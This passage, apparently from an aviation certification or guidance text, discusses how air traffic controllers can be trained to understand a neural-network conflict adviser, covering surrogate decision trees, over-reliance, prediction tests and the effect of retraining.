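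Simple rules also don't guarantee that people will understand a system. The controllers in the study by Procter and colleagues generally found Hawk easy to interpret, yet they couldn't work out why it kept giving headings to an aircraft that should have been back on its own navigation. In another case, they worked out that Hawk was treating a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, though by only 12 knots, which they considered negligible. Examples like these would be useful for training users, and instructors can also collect them for systems that use neural networks.

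For the conflict adviser, training could cover what information the network receives, the conditions in which it made more errors in testing, and what kind of solution it usually proposes. The first is the most useful for ALFA 12. A controller who knows that the adviser doesn't receive radio clearances has a good reason to check CHARLIE 56, and can know this without anyone understanding the network's weights.

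Engineers could also train a small decision tree to imitate the network, as the TAPAS project did for its displays, and teach controllers the tree. Suppose the tree correctly predicts the network's choice in 92 per cent of unseen situations. A controller who has learned it will have the wrong explanation for about one proposal in twelve and will not know which. This is tolerable if the controller uses the tree to anticipate proposals, but not if the controller relies on it as the reason to accept them.

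The risk is that end users will form such rules from experience. After the adviser has suggested fifty turns that pass behind the other aircraft, a controller may conclude that it always does this and stop checking. EXP-17 covers the validity of "the specified explanation", so it doesn't cover an explanation that the controller has inferred.

An applicant can at least test what people have learned. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed asking people to predict a model's output from its input. After training controllers, the applicant could show them 50 new traffic situations and ask what the adviser will propose, or whether it will fail. If they predict 32 of 40 ordinary cases correctly but only 3 of the 10 near the edge of the ODD, the training has taught them mainly about the situations in which they least need to predict the adviser's behaviour. The assessor should compare their results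 with those of controllers untrained on the adviser, because experienced controllers may guess many of the ordinary solutions anyway.

This knowledge applies to one version of the network. If retraining changes the preferred solution in 15 per cent of situations, controllers who know the old version will misread the new one. The applicant can find these changes by running both versions on the same recorded traffic. Under EASA's provisions, organisations should adapt their training for end users, and those that operate the system should ensure that licences and certificates take account of AI. Before the new version goes into service, the applicant therefore has to give the list of changes to whoever trains the controllers. An airline that updates its aircraft one by one has a harder problem, since its pilots may fly with both versions on the same day.
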